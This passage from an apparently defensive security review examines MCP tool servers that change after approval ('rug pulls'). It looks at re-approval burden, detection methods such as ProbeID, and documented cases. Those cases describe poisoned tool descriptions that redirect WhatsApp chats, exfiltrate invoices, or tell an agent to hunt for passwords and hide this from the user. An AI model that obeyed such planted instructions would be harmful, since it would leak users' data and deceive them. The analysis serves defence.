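Much of the gap between Bharti's and Kraishan's figures comes from the 12,743 servers that Kraishan left out, which had only one version and so couldn't show a change. If they count as unchanged, Kraishan's share of servers with any change falls from 51.1% to 21.0%, compared with Bharti's 19.1% after 89 days. The share with a silent change falls from 40.6% to 16.7%. The two studies didn't compare exactly the same fields, but after this adjustment their figures no longer seem to conflict.

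The MCPEvol-Bench figures are higher partly because they cover each server's whole published history, which averages 18 versions. They also count tools instead of servers, so a server with 50 tools counts ten times as much as one with five. They don't include a monthly rate, and each changed tool is counted once, no matter how many times it changed.

Servers also change more often when they are new. In one group that Bharti followed from the start, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. Kraishan found that half of the servers that changed at all did so within a day, and infers that users who review a server at installation have typically reviewed a version that has already changed. That would be true for someone who installed the server on the day it came out, but most users probably install it later, after the early burst of changes.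 A user who waits two months to install a new server would probably get fewer re-approval requests, and other people would have had time to find problems.

### How many questions a client would ask

To estimate the burden of asking users for approval again, Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 server packages from January 2025 to September 2026 and compared each release's tools with those of the previous one. This gave 565 updates, 337 to the official reference servers and 228 to popular third-party servers. They then counted how often a client would have questioned the user under different rules, with one question for each changed tool.

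A client that pins a tool's full definition prompts the user for approval again whenever the description, title or input schema changes, while one that pins only the input schema doesn't prompt when only the description or title changes.

Ameur and colleagues propose a narrower rule, under which the client asks the user again only if the agent's authority may have widened. The client checks whether the new schema might accept anything the old one rejected, such as a new argument or a wider range of values. If a publisher only makes an optional argument required, the agent can do nothing new, so the client accepts the change without asking. If the check is inconclusive, the client asks.

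The last row of the table describes a client that asks only if calls written for the old version might stop working.

| The client asks if... | Questions in total | Per third-party update | Per official update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description, title or input schema changed | 2,004 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| The input schema changed | 1,197 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| The agent's authority may have widened | 645 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
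| Old calls might fail | 617 | 2.6 | 0.1 |

The last two rules produce almost the same number of questions, but about different changes. Software developers care whether old calls still work, and an update that adds an optional `shell` argument passes that test. A client that used this test would have approved, without asking, 412 changes that widened what a tool accepts.

Asking only about wider authority cuts the number of questions by 68% compared with pinning the full definition. However, 807 of the 1,359 questions avoided concern tools for which only the description or title changed. A client that skips these questions loses its protection against poisoned descriptions, the best-known kind of rug pull. Including them would raise the total to at least about 1,450 and eliminate most of the reduction.

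Few of the questions concern a change that clearly matters. Ameur and colleagues judged that at least 76 changes added or widened an argument that controls what the tool acts on, where data goes or how an action runs. One example is a `webhookUrl` argument in Firecrawl, a server for collecting web pages. These 76 changes account for about 12% of the questions under the narrower rule and 4% under a full pin. There is no evidence that any of the changes was malicious.

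The totals overstate how often a client would interrupt the user, because the client can group questions. For example, one server for controlling mobile devices added the same two arguments to 37 tools, and a user could consider those changes together. If the client showed all of an update's changes on one screen, the 228 third-party updates would cause at most 228 interruptions instead of 1,895. The user would still have a lot to read. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports a median of 8 tools in a random sample of 195 servers, but one server in twenty had about 46 or more, and the largest had 300.

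In other ways, the totals are too low. They exclude 907 newly added tools, which a client would have to ask about under any of these rules. Including them brings the total to 2,911 for a full pin and 1,552 for the narrower rule. Ameur and colleagues also sampled at most 20 releases per package, so someone who installed every release would probably get more questions. They tested only servers that run on the user's machine, and the results may not apply to remote servers, which can change without a new release.

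### If one change in 10,000 were hostile

If one change in 10,000 is hostile, the 2,004 questions would contain 0.2 hostile changes on average, with an 82% chance of containing none. A user who approved everything without reading would almost always be right, and would learn from experience that reading is a waste of time. The narrower rule reduces the questions to 645 but doesn't solve this problem. If hostile changes are equally common among those questions, they would contain 0.06 on average.

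Unlike an SSH fingerprint, a tool definition can show the user which changes deserve the most attention. About 4% of the changes in the sample added or widened an argument that carries authority. If every hostile change does this, about 1 in 380 questions about such arguments would concern a hostile change, compared with 1 in 10,000 questions overall. A user who looked only at these questions would still find that nearly all of them concerned harmless changes.

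The rate of one in 10,000 is only an illustration, and evidence about the true rate is limited. Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none. Taken at face value, this result puts the share of servers with overtly poisoned descriptions below 0.027%, with 95% confidence.

The real uncertainty is greater, because Kraishan's program extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 code repositories. The same calculation for 4,238 repositories gives a limit of 0.09%. Kraishan acknowledges that the program could also miss disguised instructions, because it searched for known patterns of wording. A single search also can't identify publishers who will turn hostile later.

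In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 live servers on the public internet and flagged 47 for tool poisoning, a category that included servers whose tool definitions changed without notice. To detect such changes, the test program fetched the tool list, waited 30 seconds or called a tool, and fetched the list again. Some of the 47 may therefore have been harmless updates made between the two requests. Padilla hadn't measured how often the automated tests were wrong and asks readers to treat the counts as estimates. The three cases Padilla describes in detail are programming mistakes that an outsider could exploit, not attacks by a server's publisher. The 47 flags are therefore weak evidence that hostile publishers are common, though they make it harder to treat Kraishan's count of zero as proof that such publishers are rare.

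Rare attacks can still justify checking if each one does enough damage. Suppose it takes a minute to read a changed definition, and the reader always recognises a hostile one. If one change in 10,000 is hostile, finding one takes about 167 hours of reading on average. Few individuals would think that worthwhile, but an organisation might, because one person can read each change for a thousand colleagues who use the same servers.

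### How people answer approval prompts

The best evidence on how people answer agents' approval prompts comes from Anthropic. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, and paid testers in an experiment refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The earlier model of a publisher who may turn hostile can be used to estimate the effect of such a low refusal rate. If half of hostile turns alter the tool's definition, a user who heeds 13.6% of the alarms has a 3.3% chance of exposure over a year, only slightly below the 3.6% chance she would have if definitions were never compared.

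Users also respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that how users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. All the reports involve damage, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to harm. Users who tire of being asked about changed tools can similarly stop the questions if their client lets them accept all future changes from a server, as MCPProxy does.

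How people respond to prompts about individual calls only partly predicts how they would respond to requests to re-approve a changed tool. Anthropic describes developers facing dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day, and most tools change far less often. Rarer prompts should get more attention, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Users might do worse with changed tools than the testers did, because the commands in the experiment were obviously dangerous, while a hostile publisher would try to make a tool's new argument look ordinary.

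Much may depend on what the prompt shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on one line. Products mostly reserve side-by-side comparisons of old and new text for file edits. A client that has stored a tool's old definition could show a similar comparison when the tool changes.

Claude Code users reject the agent's plans far more often than its permission prompts. But people often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so these rejections are little evidence that they would recognise an attack.

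Some users who approve calls automatically still watch the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works best when the user can see the agent going wrong, so it would be less useful against a mail tool that copies messages to an outsider within a single call.

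A history of approvals is also poor evidence that the user trusts a server. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with work. So the client shouldn't accept a tenth update without asking just because the user approved the previous nine.

None of these studies measured how people respond when a client asks them to re-approve a changed tool. Ameur and colleagues did not study how many of their 645 questions users would find unnecessary, and leave that for future work. They expect that even 645 questions spread over 21 months would encourage people to approve without reading.

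### Would most users seldom be asked?

Defenders of pinning can reply that a few servers cause most of the changes, so people who use stable servers would seldom be asked for approval again. In Bharti's data, the busiest fifth of servers produced 94% of changes to registry entries. Ameur and colleagues found a similar pattern in tool definitions. An automatic labeller that looked for suggestive argument names flagged 84 changes as affecting authority. All of them came from six servers, and two of those servers accounted for 62. The official reference servers had no flagged changes, and even under a full pin their users would be asked for approval about once every three updates.

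This is a good argument for pinning stable servers, but it doesn't show that most users would rarely see alarms. The third-party servers in the sample were among the most downloaded on npm, so many people use servers that change often. Most people also use more than one server, and someone who picks ten at random has a 40% chance of including at least one of the 5% that change most often. Bharti also stresses that a server's tools can change while its registry entry stays the same, so the three quarters of servers whose entries never changed may include some that would trigger alarms regularly.

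Still, a question about a server that rarely changes is much more informative than one about a busy server. Suppose each publisher has the same illustrative chance as before, 0.0001 per day, of turning hostile, and that half of hostile turns alter a definition. If harmless changes prompt 100 questions a year for the busy server and one a year for the quiet server, then about one question in 5,500 concerns a hostile change for the busy server, compared with about one in 56 for the quiet server.

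A client could use this difference to decide how prominently to display an alarm. Past behaviour is a reasonable guide, because 31% of the servers whose registry entries changed in the first half of Bharti's study had changes again in the second half, while only 4% of the others had any. The client could interrupt the user when a long-stable tool changes, and collect changes from a server that changes often for review at longer intervals. Until the review, it can keep using the old version of a local server fixed to an exact version, but for a remote server it can only block the changed tools.

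## Experiments on tools that change behaviour behind an unchanged definition

A user who reads every warning about a changed definition can still miss a tool that changes only its behaviour, because a server can keep sending the same definition after its code changes. *ToolContractGate* (2026), which proposes checking calls against a stored contract, points out that such a tool can keep its read-only label while its backend starts writing records.

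Ordinary releases can also change what a tool does without changing its definition. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) sent identical calls to different releases of real servers. Two releases of the reference server for Git defined the tool identically, but the older one mistook an argument for a Git option and created a file, while the newer one rejected the call. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, let a call change data in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 refused it. A client that compares only definitions can't tell the flawed releases from the safer ones, so it would give no warning if someone restored a flawed one.

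A remote address can serve two versions of a server at once. If a call to create a repository doesn't specify who can see it, version 1.4.0 of GitHub's server makes it private and version 1.3.0 makes it public. Kim and Kang ran two copies of each version behind one address. When the client read the definition from a new copy but its call reached an old one, the old copy requested a public repository. A stored hash of the new definition would have matched the one the client read.

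### A compromised SSH server keeps its key

SSH host keys have the same limit. MITRE's *Ebury* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, describes a backdoor that steals login details from Linux servers. Attackers install it mainly by altering code libraries that the genuine OpenSSH program loads. This doesn't require a new host key, so a user's client would normally find the key it expects. *Ebury botnet alive & growing* (2024), by the security company ESET, reports that attackers have used Ebury to compromise almost 400,000 servers over the years and still controlled more than 100,000 in late 2023.

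SSH users can limit the damage a little by logging in with a key pair, which Ylonen and Lonvick note doesn't rely on the server being secure. They contrast this with password login, which gives a compromised server a working password. A tool's user has less room for such precautions, because the agent must send the tool some data and then relies on its answer.

The limit also matters more for tools because the publisher may be the attacker. Ebury's operators had to break into other people's servers, whereas a tool's publisher already controls the code.

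### How ProbeID recognises a tool

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a tool by its answers instead of its definition. While the tool is still trusted, the program generates up to 512 test inputs that fit the tool's schema, including boundary values and permitted options, then calls the tool with them and stores the answers. It also repeats calls to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

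Later, the program draws a secret random sample of the stored inputs and sends them again. It removes twelve fields that normally vary, such as timestamps and request identifiers, from both the old and new answers, and puts the remaining fields in a fixed order. It then scores each pair of answers from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different) and averages the scores. The program accepts the tool if the average is no greater than the tool's normal variation plus an allowance for chance,

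√(ln(2/δ) / 2*m*),

where *m* is the number of test inputs and δ is the acceptable probability of error, which the researchers set at 0.05. The formula assumes a random sample of inputs and calls that don't affect one another.

When several tools are presented as the trusted one, the program picks the closest match to its stored answers only if that match is close enough and clearly closer than the runner-up. Otherwise it makes no selection, and the user or another program has to choose.

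Suppose a temperature converter returns five fields, and one of them is now wrong for four out of five test inputs. If the program scores the share of fields that differ, each wrong answer scores 0.2 and the average is 0.16. If it uses an exact comparison, which scores any difference as 1, the average is 0.8. The allowance is 0.24 with 32 inputs, so the program rejects the tool only if it uses the exact comparison. With 512 inputs the allowance falls to 0.06, and the program rejects the tool with either method. The exact comparison needs fewer calls, but it works badly when answers contain harmless variation that the program hasn't removed.

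Chen and colleagues also tested these methods on stored answers from real tools, placing each genuine tool among four impostors with identical definitions. A definition hash picked the genuine tool 20% of the time, no better than chance, while ProbeID picked it 95% of the time. Exact comparison did equally well, so the improvement comes from examining behaviour rather than from a particular way of scoring it.

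The sample of test inputs has to be secret because an impostor could otherwise answer those inputs correctly and misbehave on the rest. If it answers a share ρ of all inputs correctly, it passes *m* random tests with probability ρ^*m*. For ρ = 0.9, this probability is 43% with eight tests and 3% with 32.

### Sixteen servers over eleven weeks

To learn how much real tools change, Chen and colleagues chose reputable servers that offered read-only tools without requiring an access key. They fixed each server to an exact version and recorded answers from 59 tools on 16 servers. They then sent the same inputs eleven more times over 77 days. Seven of the 59 tools changed their answers by more than their normal variation, although every server still reported its original version.

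| Tools that changed | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Three weather tools | New weather data |
| Two file tools and one tool on a reference server | Different error messages after a reinstall |
| One tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation | Not identified |

The researchers describe the weather changes as legitimate. They link the new error messages to a software library that checks inputs. The servers' own versions were fixed, but the kit they were built with accepted a wide range of versions of that library, and reinstalling the servers apparently brought in a different one. The documentation tool drifted gradually, from a distance of 0.10 after one day to 1.00 after 55 days, while two other tools on the same server didn't change. The drift may come from the online service the documentation tool queries.

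Six of the seven changes therefore have an innocent explanation, and the seventh is unexplained. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice, but nobody independently confirmed that any of the changes was harmless.

*Beyond Prompt Injection* proposes hashing the tool's code and all its packages. This would probably have flagged the reinstalled tools, but it would have missed new weather data because that data comes from outside the package.

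The count of seven leaves out three other tools that seemed to change. Two had never given a proper answer, and the third changed because someone renamed a folder on the test computer. The count may also miss real changes, because ten of the 35 tools whose answers didn't vary at the start returned an error for every input and so were barely tested.

Deciding when to raise an alarm is also harder than measuring a change. In the final round, with at most 32 inputs per tool, the exact comparison rejected only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had a single test input each, which made the allowance larger than the greatest possible distance. The comparison also rejected a tool that had merely timed out.

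### An agent with replaced tools

Chen and colleagues then gave an agent 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a set of tasks that require outside tools. The 16 tasks used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. In some runs, they replaced these servers with impostors that had identical definitions but gave wrong answers to some calls. They identified the wrong answers by repeating the agent's calls on the genuine servers.

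| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Calls checked against the genuine server | 1,476 | 1,159 |
| Calls with a wrong answer | 93 | 20 |
| Tasks with at least one wrong answer | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls that ProbeID refused | – | 102 |

Two repetitions gave the same numbers of affected tasks. ProbeID refused no calls to the genuine servers. A refused call leaves the agent without the tool's help, so a task without a wrong answer isn't necessarily done well.

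All the remaining wrong answers came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent has stored under a name. The test inputs used names with no matrix stored under them, so both the genuine server and the impostor replied that the matrix didn't exist. The other tool converts units in batches and accepts a complicated list of requests. The program could generate only seven different inputs for it, and none involved a conversion that the impostor got wrong. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped with either tool.

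The agent's success scores revealed none of this. The benchmark scored the agent as successful on every task in all four conditions, with or without impostors. The same model acted as both agent and judge, which makes the score less reliable, but a user who sees only a plausible final answer is in much the same position as the judge.

With genuine servers, ProbeID made 135,111 test calls to check tools for an agent that made 1,417 calls, or about 95 tests per agent call. In a later run, ProbeID used exact comparison with at most 32 inputs per check and made about six tests per agent call with genuine servers. Eight tasks were still affected when impostors replaced those servers. The researchers chose this setting after seeing earlier results, so it needs testing on new tasks.

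### What the test inputs can't reveal

ProbeID checks only a tool's answers. If the mail tool from the earlier example starts copying messages to its publisher but still replies "sent", ProbeID won't detect the change. Testing that tool would also mean sending mail. Chen and colleagues restrict tests to read-only calls or a sandbox, where actions have no outside effect. But the user of a remote server can't create such a sandbox unless its operator offers one, so the method is hardest to use on the tools that can do the most damage.

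Rare misbehaviour can also stay within the allowance. In a further study of 38 tools, the researchers chose in advance several ways to alter answers. Among the 22 tools that ran locally, ProbeID rejected every one that gave wrong answers to all inputs. When the alteration affected one input in twenty, it accepted 14 of the 22 even after 512 tests, because the average distance was below the allowance of 0.06 or close to it. The most variable weather tool's answers normally differed so much that ProbeID accepted an impostor that changed every answer.

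The researchers later tried a stricter rule that caught the rare alterations, but it also rejected every legitimate update that changed a tool's answers. The original rule had already rejected all 16 tools whose only change was reworded error messages. If servers change as often as measurements of their releases suggest, such a check would raise many false alarms.

Keeping the tests secret protects less against a publisher than against an impostor. Chen and colleagues warn that a server could learn the tests by observing them and adapt before the next check. If the server is remote, its publisher receives every test input during the first recording. A publisher who plans to turn hostile could save those inputs, keep answering them honestly and change the answers to everything else. The impostors in the experiments didn't do this.

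### Trust on first use, applied to behaviour

Recording a tool's answers as a reference also relies on trust on first use. If the tool was already giving wrong answers, those become the reference, and the program will reject a corrected version. The user can check some tools' first answers independently, for instance by comparing a unit converter's answers with published tables, but she may have no such standard for a search tool. Whenever a legitimate update changes the answers, somebody has to record a new reference, which requires the same trust again.

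Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, try to avoid separate test inputs by learning from the agent's own calls. Their defence, SHIELD, treats early results in a session as normal and checks later ones for missing fields, unusual numbers and other differences. It can therefore check results for the inputs the agent actually uses, including ones that no test generator would produce. However, it has no trusted result for the same input to compare against, so it has to estimate whether a new result is plausible.

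The researchers tested six models on 360 tasks with servers that returned correct results at first and corrupted ones later, without changing the tool definitions. When an agent received a corrupted result, the attack succeeded 69.5% of the time without SHIELD and 42.7% with it. SHIELD did worst against two kinds of attack. If a server withheld data, SHIELD couldn't supply what was missing. If a server returned genuine data about the wrong thing, such as another company's shares, the attack still succeeded 74% of the time. SHIELD also wrongly flagged 7.7% of correct results.

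Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that the honest period makes agents less suspicious. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they leave testing how the attack's success varies with the length of that period to future work. Agents might have accepted many of the same false results if the tool had returned them from the first call.

The honest period does affect detection, because a publisher who waits before attacking gives the program a clean reference, while one who attacks immediately can corrupt it. This removes part of the advantage of waiting, since the good behaviour that gets a tool through its first inspection later serves as evidence against it. A patient attacker can still change the results so gradually that each step looks normal. ProbeID's fixed reference is better suited to catching the accumulated change, but only if nobody has recorded a new reference in the meantime.

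## Documented cases of tools that changed after approval

Few public reports describe tools that became malicious after approval, and most come from companies that sell security products. The five cases below date from April 2025 to August 2026 and range from a researchers' demonstration to a package that copied people's email.

### A fact of the day that redirected WhatsApp messages

In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), an agent connects to two servers. One is an ordinary server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and the other belongs to an attacker. The attacker's server offers a tool named `get_fact_of_the_day`, described as returning a random fact, and the user approves the tool.

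The second time the attacker's server starts, it sends a different description under the same tool name. The new description contains instructions to redirect every WhatsApp message to a certain phone number, supposedly a proxy, and to add the user's recent chats. Clients didn't compare the new description with the old one, so the user wasn't notified. As in the Trail of Bits demonstration, the model didn't have to call the poisoned tool for the attack to work.

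Cursor and Claude Desktop still asked the user to confirm each WhatsApp message. But the planted text also included an instruction to put a long run of spaces after the greeting, which pushed the stolen chats out of view in Cursor's dialog. The user could have noticed the unfamiliar phone number. Invariant Labs found it easy to extract the chat history this way, but gave no success rate.

A hash of the tool's definition would have revealed the change if the client had saved the hash to disk, since the description changed on a restart. Pinning the server to an exact version or checking a hash of its code would not have helped, because the same program contained both descriptions from the start. A stored signing key would not have helped either, because the attacker was the publisher and could have signed both descriptions.

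Two days later, Invariant Labs added an experiment in which no tool changes. The attacker sends the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions. When the agent lists the user's chats, the model reads the message and leaks the user's contacts. The researchers found this attack slightly harder and had to disguise the text as part of the server's data. They suggest that models may give less weight to a tool's results than to its description. If so, blocking changed descriptions prevents the more reliable attack but not this one.

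### An approved name in Cursor

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of the security company Check Point describe, in *CVE-2025-54136*, a flaw in Cursor that let an attacker act before the client received any tool definition. A software project opened in Cursor can include a settings file that lists tool servers, each with a name, a launch command and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry, then ran its command whenever the user opened the project.

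The researchers got approval for an entry with a harmless command, then replaced the command with one that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. Because the entry's name had not changed, Cursor ran the new command without a new approval prompt, and ran it again every time the user opened the project. Anyone able to edit a team's shared project could have attacked colleagues this way.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but the researchers' tests showed that Cursor now asks for approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space. Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), confirms that an attacker could exploit the flaw through a shared repository or by editing the file on the target's machine.

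This vulnerability has no known victims. Tenable, another security company, says nobody exploited it before its disclosure, but people who hadn't updated could have been attacked later.

In this case, the client has to compare the launch configuration with the one recorded at approval before running the command. Checking a hash of the tool definitions would be too late, because the server can't send them until the client has launched it, and by then the attacker controls the machine.

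The fix also leaves gaps because, as Charikov and colleagues describe it, it checks only the entry. In one version of the demonstration, the new command ran a separate script file. If the approved entry had already pointed to a script in the project, an attacker could have changed the script without changing the entry. Checking the entry also doesn't catch changes to tool definitions.

### One line in a mail server

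Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, published the code for its tool server on GitHub. A developer with no connection to the company copied that code and published it on npm, the JavaScript package index, as `postmark-mcp`. According to Koi Security, which exposed the attack, the first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address that apparently belonged to the developer.

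Koi Security reports no change in that version other than the extra line in the server's code, so a client that compared tool definitions would have found them identical. The agent still got the normal reply that the email had been sent. Koi Security found the line because its scanner flagged the new version's behaviour. The developer didn't answer the company's questions but deleted the package from npm, which didn't protect people who had already installed it.

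The number of people affected is unknown. Koi Security guessed that 300 organisations were using the package, by assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and that the developer was receiving 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. But The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025, released version 1.0.16 two days later, and attracted 1,643 downloads in total. The package therefore behaved well for only two days, although Koi Security writes of tools that do so "for months", and its total downloads barely exceeded Koi Security's figure for one week. Download counts can also include automated copying by mirrors and scanners. Dave Ferguson of the security company ReversingLabs thought the attack might have been only a test, because the genuine project had just two stars on GitHub.

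The dates also affect whether this counts as a change after approval. If downloads arrived steadily at 1,500 a week, about 430 came before the hostile version and about 1,200 after it. Most users would then have received the hostile version first, so nothing changed after they approved it. Pinning the package to an exact version would have kept the hostile code in place for them, though it would have protected anyone who had installed and pinned an earlier version.

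A signing key would have helped only if the client had insisted on Postmark's, in which case it would have rejected the package from its first version. A client that stored the developer's key at first contact would have accepted version 1.0.16, because he could have signed it himself. Postmark states that it had no involvement with the package and had not published its server on npm before the incident, but it doesn't mention any signing key that a client could have used. The user's mistake resembles typing the wrong host name in SSH.

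### Microsoft's finance agent

Microsoft (2026) describes a finance team whose agent helps analysts handle suppliers' invoices. The agent uses an outside tool server to check bank details. The team's service owner reviews the server and approves it without a separate security review.

A developer later adds an instruction to the tool's description, leaving its name and the summary that users see unchanged. The agent is now told to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to its next request, supposedly to help detect fraud. If the platform doesn't require re-approval for a changed description, the new text takes effect immediately. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent includes the invoice data in its request. The server replies that the bank details are valid and passes the data to the attacker.

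A hash that included the description would have revealed this change. Microsoft mentions a change only to the description, so a hash of the input schema alone might have missed it, as might the narrower re-approval rule that Ameur and colleagues propose. A signature check would have caught the change only if the developer couldn't sign as the publisher, and Microsoft doesn't say whether the developer was the publisher or an intruder.

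Microsoft also recommends inspecting the data in outgoing calls and requiring human approval for sensitive actions. Inspecting the data could keep the invoices from being sent even if the tool's description had included the request for them from the start. Microsoft sells products that do this.

The account reads like an incident report, but it does not date the attack, name the server or explain how anyone discovered the change. Microsoft calls it an "attack pattern" and writes that its techniques were "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents", but declines to give details of any specific affected organisation. The finance team could therefore be a real victim with the details removed, a combination of several cases, or an invented example of techniques that Microsoft has encountered.

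### A server that waits for three calls

In August 2026, the security company Pillar Security found a live server built to change its text after approval. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes the server, `productivity-suite`, which has one tool for formatting text and one for summarising it. The server counts each client's tool calls and, after the third, changes the text it sends to the agent. The new text includes instructions to look for passwords and keys on the user's machine and to hide this from the user. Pillar Security triggered the change with harmless requests and found the same logic in the server's public source code.

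Because of the delay, a brief inspection would not catch the change. Padilla's test of live servers, which waited 30 seconds or called a tool before fetching the tool list again, would probably have missed it. A client that kept a hash of the approved definitions would detect the change the next time it fetched the list. Checking the server's address or its publisher's signature would not help, because the address stays the same and the publisher could sign both versions.

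The server also sends its hostile instructions through prompts, which are ready-made instructions that a server can offer separately from its tools. A client that pins only tools, even with a hash of every tool definition, would not detect a changed prompt.

The attacker tried to get the server into other people's projects. On 10 August, one GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests (proposed changes to someone else's code) in about 74 minutes, and 17 of them added the server's web address to a project's tool settings. When Fogel checked, 19 were closed, four were still open, and no maintainer had merged any of them through GitHub. Fogel reports no victims.

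The server was online and the account targeted unrelated projects, so this was more than a laboratory demonstration. But the account had also published the server's source code, which is unusual for someone who wants to steal passwords. The account may have belonged to a careless thief, a prankster or someone running an unauthorised test.

The table classifies the five cases by the assumptions of trust on first use that failed.

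| Case | Status | Assumption that failed | Record that would have revealed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Demonstration | The client compares; the publisher stays honest | Hash of the definition |
| Cursor | Vulnerability, no known victim | The client compares | Launch configuration |
| postmark-mcp | Attack on real users, none named | The name belongs to the right party; the publisher stays honest | Exact version, for users who installed an earlier one |
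| Finance agent | Attack pattern, no organisation named | The client compares; the publisher or its developer stays honest | Hash that includes the description |
| Deadbugz | Attempted attack, no reported victim | The client compares; the publisher stays honest | Hash of the definition, and another for prompts |

If Postmark had had its own signing key, checking against it could have exposed the impostor before any change. A tool's name alone would not have revealed the change in any of the five cases.

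### The search for a confirmed victim

Secondary sources disagree on whether a rug pull has harmed anyone outside a laboratory. *MCP rug pull*, a review by PolicyLayer, which sells software for restricting tool calls, found no confirmed attack with a named victim as of 19 April 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, said in a May 2026 paper that rug pulls have occurred in production.

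The paper's claim comes from Wondrasek's *Tool Poisoning, Tool Shadowing, and Rugpull Attacks* (2026), an article on a software company's website. The article's only example of a rug pull in use is postmark-mcp. Wondrasek writes that users with automatic updates began leaking email, but doesn't cite a report that identifies any of them. The original report, by Koi Security, doesn't name a victim either.

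Both sources rely on the same incident but classify it differently. PolicyLayer excludes postmark-mcp because it was "a compromised package on first install". That is true for people who first installed version 1.0.16, but not for those who already had an earlier version. For those earlier users, the incident meets PolicyLayer's own definition of a rug pull, which includes changes in behaviour behind an unchanged tool definition.

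Wondrasek's article explains rug pulls as changes to tool descriptions, which never enter the user's code and which no package index could help to detect. The postmark-mcp attack does not fit this explanation, because it changed the code of a package on a public index, where Koi Security detected it. The attack supports the claim that a tool server has turned hostile after release, but not the claim that a hostile description has done harm in production.

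None of the later reports names a victim of a hostile definition change. Microsoft's account could conceal a real one, but nobody outside the company can check. The Deadbugz server changed its descriptions, but there is no evidence that it reached a user. Fogel also mentions another package, documented by Koi Security, that began as a working command tool and became hostile through an update, but that attack too came through the server's code.

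The lack of a named victim is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a victim would have to notice the theft, trace it to a tool and agree to go public. In the finance example, the analyst gets a normal answer, and stolen passwords may not be used until months later. Kraishan's search of server code found no overtly poisoned descriptions. This is better evidence that the attacks are rare because it didn't depend on victims coming forward, although the search could have missed disguised instructions.

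The cases also cannot be used to estimate how often tools become malicious. Researchers published them because they were new or alarming, and companies that sell protection have a reason to publicise threats. Nobody knows how many attacks went undiscovered. The three reported attacks (postmark-mcp, the command tool and Deadbugz) suggest a total of about six if researchers discover half of all such attacks, or about 300 if they discover one in a hundred.

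A single case is still enough to disprove a claim that a safeguard always works, regardless of how common such attacks are or why someone reported it. The WhatsApp demonstration shows that pinning exact versions doesn't always work, and postmark-mcp shows the same for hashing tool definitions.

The cases probably also overrepresent attacks that are easy to find. Koi Security could examine the postmark-mcp package because it was public, and anyone could fetch the Deadbugz server's descriptions before and after three calls. If the operator of a remote mail server started copying messages without changing the tool's definition, outsiders would have no code to inspect and no change in the definition to notice. None of the five cases is like this, perhaps only because nobody was in a position to discover one.
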